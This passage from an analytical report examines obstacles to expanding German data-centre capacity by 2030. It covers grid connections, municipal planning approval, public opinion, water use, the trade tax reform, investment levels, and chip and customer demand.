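Google's abandoned site in Mittenwalde is the clearest case of a project that failed for lack of power. The company had land and money and needed no outside tenant, but it had problems with the grid connection. Microsoft has postponed its further plans in the Rhineland for the same reason. In a Borderstep study that BÖRSE ONLINE covered in November 2026, around 80 percent of the operators and experts surveyed called limited grid connection capacity the biggest challenge. The Google and Microsoft cases support this view, although operators have an interest in stressing a problem that others have to solve.

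In Groß-Gerau, south-west of Frankfurt, a planned data centre failed for political reasons that a faster grid connection would not have changed. Early in 2026 the town council voted against the project, worth 2.5 billion euros, after extensive local protests, according to Stenlund. If that sum covered only the building and its technical equipment, it would have paid for around 190 MW, or 6 percent of the increase needed for the overall target.

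The gigafactory has been delayed partly because the EU had to change the rules of its supercomputing programme before the European Commission could invite bids. The Commission first planned to do so at the end of 2025, but in July 2026 the German government told parliament that preparations for the tender were still under way. German companies also failed to agree on a joint bid in 2025. To open the gigafactory by 2030, a winner chosen in mid-2027 would need a site that already has a grid connection or the promise of one, because a typical new site needs that promise by the end of 2027.

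Four cases are too few to rank the causes, and they are not a random sample. The press reports when a well-known company withdraws or a council votes against a project, but not when a small developer lets a purchase option expire. The cases suggest that power is the main obstacle for companies that already have land and money, while projects close to towns can fail earlier.

### Will municipalities approve new sites?

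A large data centre outside an existing industrial area usually needs a new local development plan (Bebauungsplan), which sets out what may be built on the land. The municipal council has to adopt the plan, and a developer has no legal right to one. The plan is therefore much harder to get than the building permit, which the authority must grant if the project complies with the rules. A new plan typically takes around two years because it requires environmental studies and public consultation.

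A developer that started this process in December 2026 would have a plan at the end of 2028 and a building permit in mid-2029. After two years of construction, the site would open in mid-2031. Some steps can overlap, but a site without a suitable plan is now almost as unlikely to deliver capacity by 2030 as one without a promised grid connection. Old power station sites have an advantage because the land is often already designated for industry.

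Land is scarce only in some places. The Lübbenau site covers about 13 hectares for 200 MW. At that density, the whole increase in the overall target would fit on about 200 hectares, less than many large industrial estates cover. The difficulty is finding a plot near a substation, with fibre links and a willing municipality, particularly around Frankfurt.

Opinion polls suggest that most Germans would accept a data centre. In Bitkom's *Trotz Kritik am Energieverbrauch* (2026), published on 2 September, 66 percent of respondents favoured a new data centre in their own town, while 88 percent thought data centres use too much energy. If both figures refer to the same respondents, at least 54 percent held both views. Elektroniknet's *Breite Zustimmung zu Rechenzentrumsausbau* summarises a similar result from a YouGov poll for an industry alliance led by eco. A majority supported more data centres,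 but many saw problems with energy demand, grids and water.

The industry commissioned both polls, which asked about data centres in general. People may answer differently when they know the building will be 200 metres from their home and have dozens of diesel generators. Councils also hear more from residents who object than from those who are mildly in favour. The 66 percent figure is therefore evidence that the public does not generally reject data centres, but it does little to predict the next vote in a town like Groß-Gerau.

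Most German data centres use little water, so the common objection about water use is weak for them. According to BÖRSE ONLINE, 65 percent use at most 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, and only about a third use evaporative cooling, which accounts for most of the demand. At 0.1 litres, the example site, which has 100 MW of computing equipment and uses 840 GWh a year, would need 84,000 cubic metres of water a year, about as much as 1,800 people use at home. With evaporative cooling at an assumed 1 litre per kilowatt-hour, it would need as much as 18,000 people use at home, which could be a serious problem for a small town in a dry summer.

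### What would the trade tax reform change?

Municipalities often gain little from a data centre. Dietzenbach, a town of about 35,000 people where EdgeConneX and Maincubes also plan sites, expects around 100 skilled jobs and higher tax revenue from Google. Stenlund notes that the revenue is uncertain because international technology companies can report profits in other countries.

The local trade tax (Gewerbesteuer) makes this worse, because the towns where a company operates split it according to the wages paid in each. If a company pays 10 million euros in trade tax and its data centre accounts for 2 percent of its wages, the data centre's town gets about 200,000 euros. Most of the rest goes to the towns where the company has its offices.

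By early September 2026, the cabinet had adopted a reform for data centres, according to Bitkom. Rinke and Burger say it aims to move tax revenue from the town where a company has its headquarters to the town that attracts the data centre. For wind and solar farms, German law already bases 90 percent of the split between towns on installed capacity and 10 percent on wages. Under a similar formula, a town with half of the company's data centre capacity would receive about 4.5 million euros in the example, instead of 200,000.

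That could persuade some councils, but the reform only divides profits that the company declares in Germany. AI sites may also declare little profit in their first years, because their owners write off billions of euros of chips over about five years. The reform would also take revenue from the towns with the headquarters, and cabinet approval alone does not change the law. For the 2030 target, it would mainly help projects whose development plans are before a council in 2027.

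### Is there enough money?

Investment in German data centres reached a record 23.5 billion euros in 2026, 57 percent more than in 2025. Bitkom calls Brandenburg the year's rising star, while Hesse remains the largest location. The increase is strong evidence that investors are still interested in Germany despite its electricity prices.

Most of the money goes into computers. No split has been published for 2026, but in 2025 operators spent 12 billion euros on IT hardware and 3.5 billion on buildings and their technical equipment, according to a Bitkom press release. The slides on the same study put buildings at 3.3 billion, so hardware made up 77 to 78 percent of the total. About 2.5 billion euros of the spending on buildings went into equipment and installations, which leaves about 1 billion for everything else, including the shell.

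If the shares were the same in 2026, around 18 billion euros went into hardware and 5.2 billion into buildings. The building figure is the better indicator for the target, because new servers in an old hall add no IT connection load. At 13 million euros per megawatt, 5.2 billion euros pays for about 400 MW. Germany needs to add about 650 MW a year from 2027 to 2030 to double its capacity, which would take 8.5 billion euros a year. Spending on buildings would have to rise by more than 60 percent from its 2026 level. That seems possible after a year in which total investment grew by 57 percent, but the increase has to come soon because buildings take at least two years to finish.

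Meeting the AI target requires adding about 330 to 360 MW a year. Including chips and buildings, this costs 14 to 15 billion euros a year, compared with about 6 billion for the 140 MW added in 2026. Large companies such as Google and Schwarz can pay for their projects from their profits. Smaller developers need loans, and banks will usually want a long lease with a reliable tenant as well as a grid connection. Higher interest rates or a fall in AI investment worldwide would affect these developers first.

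The German state could close only a tiny part of a funding gap. The federal government told parliament that its draft 2027 budget sets aside 80 million euros for the European project on distributed computing, up from at most 5 million in 2026. Even if it all went to an AI site, it would pay for less than 2 MW. The promised purchase of computing time from a gigafactory could matter more, because a guaranteed customer makes borrowing easier.

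### Are there enough chips and customers?

Chip supply is unlikely to decide whether Germany meets the target. At 1.5 kW each, the remaining 1,330 to 1,450 MW would power 890,000 to 970,000 AI chips, or around 230,000 a year. Nvidia alone sells several million a year. German buyers may have to wait behind larger American customers, and a shortage of memory or a new export restriction could delay individual sites. However, operators can order chips much later than transformers, and a data hall counts towards the overall target before its chips arrive.

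Customer demand is the greater uncertainty, especially for AI. A survey in *Unternehmen wollen Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026) found that location matters to 97 percent of companies when they choose a cloud provider, and that all would prefer Germany. But stating a preference in a survey does not commit a company to paying more for it, and some will accept a Finnish site if a provider there offers the same computing for 9 percent less.

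Demand for training comes from especially few customers. Few German companies develop large models of their own, so a 200 MW training site depends on one or two customers, and most of the potential ones are foreign and can choose another country. Demand for running finished models is broader, because banks, manufacturers and public authorities all use them, but each needs much less capacity. Schwarz depends less on outside customers in Lübbenau because it can use part of the site for its own supermarkets and cloud business. A developer without a comparable business has to find tenants before it can borrow, even if it has a grid connection. If that takes until 2028, a site that still has to be built will probably open too late for the target.
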